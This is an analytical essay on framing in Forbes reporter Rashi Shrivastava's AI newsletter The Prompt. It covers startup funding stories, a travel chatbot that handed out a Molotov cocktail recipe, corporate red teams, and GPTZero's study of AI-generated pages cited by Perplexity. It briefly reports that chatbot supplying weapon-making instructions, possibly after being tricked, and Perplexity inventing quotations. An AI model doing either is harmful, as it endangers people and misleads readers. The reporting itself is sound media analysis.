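# The Prompt, Rashi Shrivastava's AI newsletter at Forbes: themes and framing

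## What the newsletter is and how two issues present the news

The Prompt is a newsletter about artificial intelligence from Forbes, the American business magazine. Rashi Shrivastava, a Forbes staff writer, writes it alongside articles on AI funding, talent and harms. Shrivastava also announces issues on the social network Bluesky, and two of those posts, both from 2025, show how an issue presents its news. Both issues have a headline taken from the lead story and, under it, a line beginning with "Plus" that advertises a second item.

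One issue leads with Accordance, a startup that builds AI for accountants and had raised $13 million. The issue's "Plus" line is about a travel chatbot that gave out a recipe for a Molotov cocktail. The other issue leads with Manifest AI, a research lab that claims it can give AI models better memory, and its "Plus" line is about a record infrastructure deal.

The four items show which stories came first and second, and who or what each one is about. They can't establish when the newsletter began, how often it goes out, how often it returns to a subject, which people Shrivastava interviews repeatedly or how she covers regulation. None of the four is about a law or a regulator, but that means very little in such a small sample. A post announcing an issue is also partly an advertisement, so it might not mention, for example, a sceptic Shrivastava quotes halfway through the lead story.

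### Themes and frames

A theme is a subject that recurs from issue to issue, such as funding or AI errors. Anyone with a full list of headlines could count how often each theme appears. Framing is how the writer treats a subject, emphasizing some aspects over others and so influencing what the reader sees as the point. Stories on the same theme, such as a startup's new funding, might emphasize the investors' bet, a profession whose work is about to change, or a price that looks too high.

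*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition. To frame something is to select parts of what one perceives and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a certain definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salience means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable information is to an audience. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Journalists presented certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, judged them to be atheistic aggressors, and commended US support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in a news story contain none of them.

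Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and offered two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the first programme. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. With the first, 400 people would die for certain. With the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the first programme this time.

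A headline writer has more room to frame the news than the experiment allowed. Both versions of the experiment contained the same information, but a headline has to leave most of the information out. Entman treats omissions as seriously as inclusions, since readers can hardly weigh an explanation or remedy they never see.

Reese (2001), in *Prologue--Framing public life*, defines frames more strictly, as "organizing principles that are socially shared and persistent over time", and considers a frame most interesting when it amounts to something bigger than one story. Reese discusses an earlier analysis of an article about an anti-abortion rally in Wichita. The article's idea that the abortion debate is a matter of conflict and confrontation comes close to a frame, because a reporter could apply it to later rallies and it would shape what counted as relevant each time. The idea that the protesters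 wanted to change the law only describes their position. Some scholars do treat a theme as a frame because it also gives a story its structure, but Reese thinks the concept loses most of its value that way.

Entman's four functions apply to a single item, so a reader can look for them in one headline from The Prompt, but Reese's test requires a run of issues. Even a complete count of themes would not satisfy it because, as Reese points out, the most important frame may not be the most frequent.

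### Accordance and the travel chatbot

The first issue's lead story centres on Accordance, a company that builds a product and has raised money, and both facts count in its favour. The story emphasises Accordance as the solution and leaves the problem mostly implicit, which is that accountants have work AI could take over or make easier. Much startup coverage is framed this way, so the approach is not unique to Shrivastava.

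According to the trade publication International Accounting Bulletin, which covered the same launch, Accordance wants to help professionals through the "intricate web of regulations and exceptions" in tax and accounting. Its founders, David Yue and Finsam Samson, are former financial-technology entrepreneurs and Stanford AI researchers who developed Accordance in 2024. An accountant would probably want to know how often the software gets an exception wrong, but the funding total reflects only investors' judgement of the company's business prospects.

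*Accordance Raises $13M for AI Platform for Tax and Accounting Practices* (O'Bannon, 2025) divides the $13 million into $10 million of seed funding, led by Khosla Ventures, and $3 million of pre-seed funding, led by General Catalyst. Seed and pre-seed rounds are a company's earliest funding from outside investors. "$13 million" sounds more like one large vote of confidence than "$10 million on top of an earlier $3 million," although both describe the same sum, just as the two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes.

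Shrivastava's post gives the amount raised but does not name the investors, who include the venture firms NEA, Bain Capital Ventures and Sequoia Capital, as well as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's investment makes this partly a story about a model developer taking a stake in a company that brings AI into a profession. Readers who don't know about it may picture only a small independent firm entering the accounting business. A short post has to omit nearly everything, so the missing names are no sign of concealment, and the issue itself may well include them.

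O'Bannon attributes both the launch and the sum to the company's own announcement, but the article's introductory line describes the product as an "AI expert" with "comprehensive knowledge of global regulations" without attributing those words to anyone. Shrivastava is more restrained, briefly describing Accordance as a company that builds AI for accountants without saying whether the product is any good.

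Harm appears in this issue under "Plus", in a line about a travel chatbot that gave out instructions for making a petrol bomb. This is obviously wrong, since nobody expects a travel service to supply such a thing, but the cause is much less clear. If a customer stumbled on the recipe while planning a holiday, the fault would seem to lie with whoever released the product. If someone deliberately tricked the chatbot, the story would be partly about that person's skill and partly about how well the company had prepared for such attempts. One could also trace the failure to the developer of the underlying model, or to the lack of any rule requiring tests before release. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and because the line has the chatbot as its subject, readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

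In the lead item, a company offers AI as a source of specialist help, while in the second, an AI product gives help that it should have refused. The newsletter doesn't connect the two, though a reader might, and might wonder what an accounting assistant would do with a question it shouldn't or can't answer. Entman distinguishes between scattering contrary facts through the news and challenging the dominant frame. The chatbot item is at most a contrary fact. It concerns a different product and a different kind of failure, so it leaves the favourable account of Accordance unchallenged.

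### Manifest AI and the record deal

The second issue also leads with a young organisation, Manifest AI, and presents the lab's technique as the remedy for poor memory in AI models. It describes the memory improvement as the lab's claim, a plainer attribution than in the Accordance lead. Shrivastava's post does not name the cofounders, but Deep Tech Week's *Jacob Buckman*, a conference biography, identifies them as Buckman and Carles Gelada, who started the lab in 2023.

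"Memory" here refers to how a language model keeps track of earlier text. Most large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each new piece of text with everything before it. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the work of comparison. An older approach, recurrence, keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it as the model processes the text. The work grows only in proportion to the length, but the summary can lose details, and older recurrent models were slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before.

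TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman*, the page for a podcast interview, describes Manifest AI's architecture, Power Retention, as combining attention's ability to process text in parallel with the linear growth in computation that recurrence allows. The promised speed-ups are more than tenfold in training and more than a hundredfold in inference (running a finished model). Manifest AI has also released PowerCoder, a coding model with 3 billion parameters, which it made by further training an existing model, StarCoder, to use the new method.

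If the headline refers to Power Retention, as seems likely, "better memory" combines the claim that a model can take in long texts with less computation and the claim that it makes better use of them. A model could process a thousand pages efficiently and still miss the sentence that matters on page 400. The interview treats the usefulness of context as something to measure separately, for instance by checking how much better a model predicts the next words as it sees more of the text. The biography goes further and presents longer context as a way past hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) and unreliability. This is a much larger claim than a faster architecture, and a speaker biography is weak support for it.

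"Memory" is still a reasonable word for a general newsletter, since few readers would open an issue about the scaling of attention. But it suggests a comparison with human memory and presents the lab's work as fixing a familiar weakness. Describing the work as "a cheaper way to process long documents" would emphasize cost instead, and would invite readers to ask who saves the money.

In this issue, the "Plus" line is about money. It doesn't name a deal, but the most likely candidate is the partnership that NVIDIA, the chipmaker, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced on September 22, 2025, for data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. NVIDIA quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling it "the biggest AI infrastructure project in history", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The line could instead refer to a $300 billion contract between OpenAI and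 the software company Oracle, which ITdaily's *Nvidia won’t invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all* places in the same month. That contract was three times the size of NVIDIA's proposed investment, so which deal was the biggest depends on whether one counts dollars or gigawatts.

If the line does refer to the NVIDIA partnership, the word "deal" overstated how firm the agreement was. OpenAI (2025) described it as a letter of intent, under which NVIDIA "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as each gigawatt came into use. By February 2026, Huang was telling reporters that the sum was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Later that month, the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). A 2025 newsletter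 can't fairly be faulted for what happened in 2026, but the conditions were in the original announcement, and superlatives tend to obscure such conditions.

### What goes first

Both issues lead with a young company's product or technique and put the item with wider consequences second. The order is most striking in the Manifest AI issue, where a small lab comes before a record-size infrastructure deal. Shrivastava may prefer to lead with a story that readers won't have seen elsewhere and put the news everyone is covering second. That would explain the order in both issues, but so would a preference for good news about startups, and two issues are too few to tell which explanation is right.

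The order may also matter less to readers than it seems. Placement can make information salient, but Entman notes that even a single mention in an obscure part of a text can be highly salient if it fits what the reader already believes. For example, someone who distrusts chatbots may remember the Molotov cocktail but forget what Accordance does.

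## Themes in Shrivastava's other AI reporting

Shrivastava also writes Forbes articles outside The Prompt. They show which subjects interest her, but not what the newsletter contained. Since 2023 she has written about the money behind AI, the people who build it and the harm it can do. The best documented of these articles is a June 2024 story about the AI search company Perplexity. Other outlets covered the study behind the story, Perplexity's reply, and its dispute with Forbes at the time.

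### Money

Shrivastava covered the $64 million seed round of Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI to solve mathematical problems. As in the newsletter's Accordance issue, the news was that investors had backed a young company. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Axiom aims to turn the world's mathematics textbooks, journals and papers into software that creates new problems along with solutions people can check. The founders are Carina Hong, a Stanford PhD student, and Shubho Sengupta, a former Meta researcher who helped develop that company's Llama models.

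Axiom has since produced some evidence that its software works. By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers containing its proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Researchers give Axiom's system a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates it into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and writes a proof. A separate program then checks every step, so readers don't have to take the company's word for the reasoning, although someone still has to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem correctly. Human mathematicians write the explanation that accompanies the proof.

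Axiom had also raised another $200 million, at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Its investors face the harder question of whether mathematics needs a specialist company. A week before the Axios report, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, called Axiom's work "complementary, but different", because it pairs a conventional paper with a proof a computer can check.

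Shrivastava reported that Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, was in talks to raise money at a $1.8 billion valuation. Such talks can collapse or end at a different price, but this report seems to have held up. According to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Legora Raises $550 Million for US Expansion* (2026), a March 2026 round valued Legora at $5.55 billion, triple its valuation the previous October. The October valuation was therefore about $1.85 billion.

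*Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Legora raised a further $550 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $8.8 billion. Its valuation had grown almost fivefold in a year. Its annual recurring revenue had just passed $200 million, so investors were valuing the company at roughly 44 times that revenue. The revenue shows that customers will pay for the product, but the valuation also reflects investors' expectations of much more growth, which could be wrong.

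Shrivastava has also written about CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and has borrowed against its chips. Investors in Axiom and Legora can lose their money, but neither company has to repay them on a fixed date. CoreWeave has to repay its lenders, who can take the chips if it doesn't. Chips lose value as faster ones come out. If demand for AI computing fell, CoreWeave's income would drop just as its chips became harder to sell, which could leave lenders with collateral worth less than the loan.

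In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but the company lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest on its debt came to $846 million, or about 23 cents for every dollar of revenue. CoreWeave planned capital spending of at least $37 billion for the year, nearly three times its expected revenue. It also had a backlog of about $132.5 billion in undelivered orders, which is reassuring as long as those customers can pay.

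In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). One analyst called the company "a structurally challenged business". Unsecured debt has no collateral behind it, so CoreWeave can still borrow against chips.

### Talent and harm

Shrivastava's reporting on talent includes former employees' accounts of Meta's AI group. Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, and they know things the company would never announce. They may also be more critical, and their first-hand knowledge ends when they leave. Stories about talent overlap with stories about money, because investors in a startup as young as Axiom was rely largely on its founders' careers, including Sengupta's years at Meta.

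For a 2023 story, Shrivastava interviewed the leaders of corporate red teams, the staff who attack their own company's AI systems to find flaws before outsiders do. Unlike the former Meta employees, they know the attacks in detail but would find it awkward to tell a reporter that their employer had released a product too early. They also tend to recommend more and better red teaming inside the company, while an outside researcher describing the same flaws might ask for independent tests or a law requiring them.

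Another 2023 story was about AI-generated work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. A client who paid for a person's writing and got a chatbot's has a complaint, as do freelancers who lost the job to someone working ten times as fast, but a client who knew about the AI and likes the result does not. Any rule against AI-generated work is hard to enforce because freelancers can disguise the text. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), a small test with 49 samples, the detector GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94 percent on text straight from the model DeepSeek to 52 percent after a paraphrasing tool had reworded the text to seem human.

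Shrivastava's 2025 story about AI companions for the elderly could fit under either harm or business. A company selling a companion will naturally present it as a remedy for loneliness. A critic might say it gives relatives a reason to visit less often. Both could be right about different people, and a satisfied user's testimony wouldn't show how common either outcome is.

### How GPTZero tested Perplexity

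In June 2024 Shrivastava reported on a study that found AI-written pages among the sources Perplexity cites. The study was by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Perplexity searches the web, and a language model then writes a reply with links to the pages it used. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce hallucinations because the model has web pages to work from.

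Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, explains the method in *Second-Hand Hallucinations*. The researchers tested three kinds of search: those that Perplexity recommends to new users, travel searches, and searches about AI and technology. They entered a prompt and scanned the sources in the answer with GPTZero's browser extension. If the extension flagged none as AI-generated, they clicked a related search that Perplexity suggested and scanned again. They continued until the extension flagged a source, then averaged the number of searches this took.

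In one example, the researchers started with a recommended search, "What is Apple Intelligence", then clicked through to a question about the iPhone's user experience and another about processing AI on the device or in the cloud. The third answer cited a company blog post that GPTZero's software rated as entirely AI-generated. Most of the recommended searches took about three questions to reach a source rated as AI-generated.

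GPTZero had ChatGPT write five prompts for each of the other two categories, travel and AI. Perplexity did better on travel. Searches about hiking in the Alps and safaris in South Africa kept leading to the same specialist websites, though two other travel prompts led to a flagged source within three searches. All five AI prompts led directly to a flagged source.

Across more than 100 prompts, users entered an average of three before encountering an AI-generated source, according to the passage of Shrivastava's story that Nieman Lab quotes. The travel and AI categories had only ten starting prompts between them, so the total of more than 100 probably includes the follow-up searches.

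### What an average of three prompts means

The figure is consistent with well under a third of Perplexity's sources being AI-generated, because each answer cites several sources and one AI-generated source is enough to end the count. If an answer has *n* sources, each with the same independent chance *p* of being AI-generated, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average number of searches needed is 1 divided by that chance. An average of three searches then requires a *p* of only about 5 percent with eight sources per answer, or about 10 percent with four. These are rough estimates because real searches in a chain are related.

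False alarms could also inflate the count. GPTZero claimed 97 percent accuracy at the time, according to Android Authority's *Study finds Perplexity uses AI-generated content as sources, amplifying hallucinations* (2024). If that meant the software wrongly flagged 3 percent of human-written pages, an answer with eight human-written sources would have about a 22 percent chance of including at least one flagged page, and the researchers would report an AI-generated source every four or five searches even if there were none.

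False alarms probably explain less of the result than this suggests, judging by later tests of newer versions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled very few of them as AI. The error rate rose tenfold when the analysis also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results, so it matters how GPTZero's researchers treated borderline pages. GPTZero now advertises a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). At that rate, false alarms would end a search chain only about once in 150 searches.

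GPTZero had a commercial interest in the result, because people have more need for a detector if they believe more of the web is AI-generated. The company used its own detector to decide which text counted as AI-generated. It also chose the topics, and Perplexity did worst on AI, a topic that may attract unusually large amounts of automated blogging. GPTZero still publishes similar investigations. In 2026 it scanned speeches at the United Nations General Assembly and reported that one word in five was AI-generated.

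According to Android Authority, Forbes ran the content through a different detector and got the same result. That makes it less likely that a quirk of GPTZero's software produced the flags, but the second check can't correct for the choice of prompts.

The scans can detect that AI wrote a page, but they can't detect hallucinations. Tian argues correctly that if the sources are AI hallucinations, the output is too, but he doesn't identify an error in Perplexity's answer about festivals in Kyoto, which relied entirely on one AI-generated LinkedIn article. A search about floating markets in Vietnam is a better example. Perplexity recommended the Cai Be market, which had closed permanently after the Covid-19 pandemic began, repeating a mistake from an AI-generated page. A study that checked the facts in every flagged source would have supported the word "hallucination" much better.

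### Perplexity's reply and a later audit

Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitri Shevelenko, told Forbes that the study was not a "comprehensive evaluation" of the company's sources, which was fair given the small set of starting prompts. He also said that Perplexity gives websites trust scores and uses its own software to detect AI-generated content. As Android Authority pointed out, this didn't explain why so much of that content got through. Using detection software also makes it hard for Perplexity to argue that AI authorship is irrelevant to quality.

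Two years later, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) did a more comprehensive evaluation in *Synthetic Sources?*, putting 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. They collected all the sources the engines cited, rather than stopping at the first AI-generated one. They could extract text from 19,154 pages, and Pangram, a rival to GPTZero, classified about 16 percent of those pages as AI-generated.

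| Search engine | Share of cited sources judged AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The audit supports the main point of Shrivastava's story, since it found that Perplexity still cites AI-generated pages. At eight sources per answer, close to Perplexity's average in the audit, a 9.4 percent share would put an AI-generated page in about one of every two searches. This doesn't prove that Perplexity got worse after 2024, because the topics and the detector were different and the web now contains more AI-written text.

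But the audit also makes Perplexity a strange company to single out. Microsoft's Copilot had almost three times its share, and Google's Gemini was well above it too. GPTZero had tested only Perplexity, so readers in 2024 couldn't tell whether the problem was one careless company or AI search in general. The later figures suggest it was AI search in general, at least for 2026.

Allaham and Diakopoulos treat their figures as a lower bound. Before the audit, they tested both detectors on 200 human-written and 200 AI-generated texts, and neither made a mistake. They then tested them on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. Each detector missed about 30 percent, assuming AI wrote all of the articles. A detector that almost never mislabels human writing can therefore still miss a lot of AI text. The audit covered only English questions relevant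 to the United States. The researchers also warn that AI-generated text isn't necessarily bad, a caveat missing from GPTZero's study.

### The dispute between Forbes and Perplexity

Forbes had its own dispute with Perplexity in June 2024. On June 6 it published an investigation into a secret drone project run by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Perplexity published its own version the next day, according to Language Log's *AI plagiarism again*. It also sent that version to subscribers as a notification and turned it into a podcast and a YouTube video. Forbes's lawyers then sent a letter accusing Perplexity of "willful infringement", Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. They demanded that the company remove the material, hand over the advertising revenue from it and promise not to do it again.

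Forbes's chief content officer, Randall Lane, attacked Perplexity in public as well. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had boasted that it was Forbes's second-largest source of referrals. *When your business news content gets stolen by AI* (Roush, 2024) reproduces Lane's reply that referrals made up only about 3 percent of Forbes's audience and that Perplexity ranked 54th among Forbes's traffic sources. Srinivas told the Associated Press that Perplexity "never ripped off content from anybody", but conceded that Forbes had been right to want sources displayed more prominently (O'Brien, 2024, *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business*).

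When Shrivastava's story came out, Forbes was threatening legal action against Perplexity, the company the story criticised. This gave Forbes a reason to welcome the GPTZero study, and readers needed to know about the dispute to judge the story. One of GPTZero's examples also involved the subject of the dispute. Perplexity recommended a search for "Eric Schmidt's AI Drones", which led straight to an AI-generated source. The overlap may only reflect how heavily Perplexity was promoting the topic that week.

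The dispute is much weaker evidence about how Shrivastava framed the story. If a grudge had shaped the framing, one might expect Forbes to skip the second detector or leave out Shevelenko's criticism of the study, but it did neither. Android Authority, which was not involved in the dispute, used harsher language than the passage Nieman Lab quotes, saying the chatbot would "regurgitate" hallucinations as fact. But it was following Forbes and GPTZero, so its article can't show that an outlet without a grievance would have picked the subject.

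Other organisations had also found fault with Perplexity. O'Brien describes how an Associated Press reporter got it to invent quotations from a former town official on Martha's Vineyard. This was a first-hand hallucination, produced by a writing feature that didn't search the web. Amazon was reviewing claims that Perplexity scraped news sites without approval (Hadero, 2024, *Amazon is reviewing reports that Perplexity AI is scraping online news content*). The magazine company Condé Nast sent its own legal letter in July, according to Engadget's *Condé Nast has reportedly accused AI search startup Perplexity of plagiarism*. Publishers share Forbes's interest in being paid and credited, so their complaints are not fully independent support. The 2026 audit is better evidence because university researchers conducted it and also tested Perplexity's competitors.

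Forbes accused Perplexity of taking good reporting without proper credit, while GPTZero accused it of relying on bad sources. Credit and payment would address the first complaint, and better filtering the second. Both remedies would benefit a magazine that employs reporters, because a search engine that filtered out AI-written pages would need human-written ones more.

Other publishers have since taken the copyright argument to court. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss their case or move it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). The ruling concerned where the case belonged and left open whether Perplexity had infringed anything. The New York Times sued in December 2025, and its complaint emphasizes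 Perplexity's "skip the links" slogan, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). CNN sued in 2026, and a Perplexity spokesperson responded, "You can’t copyright facts", according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*.
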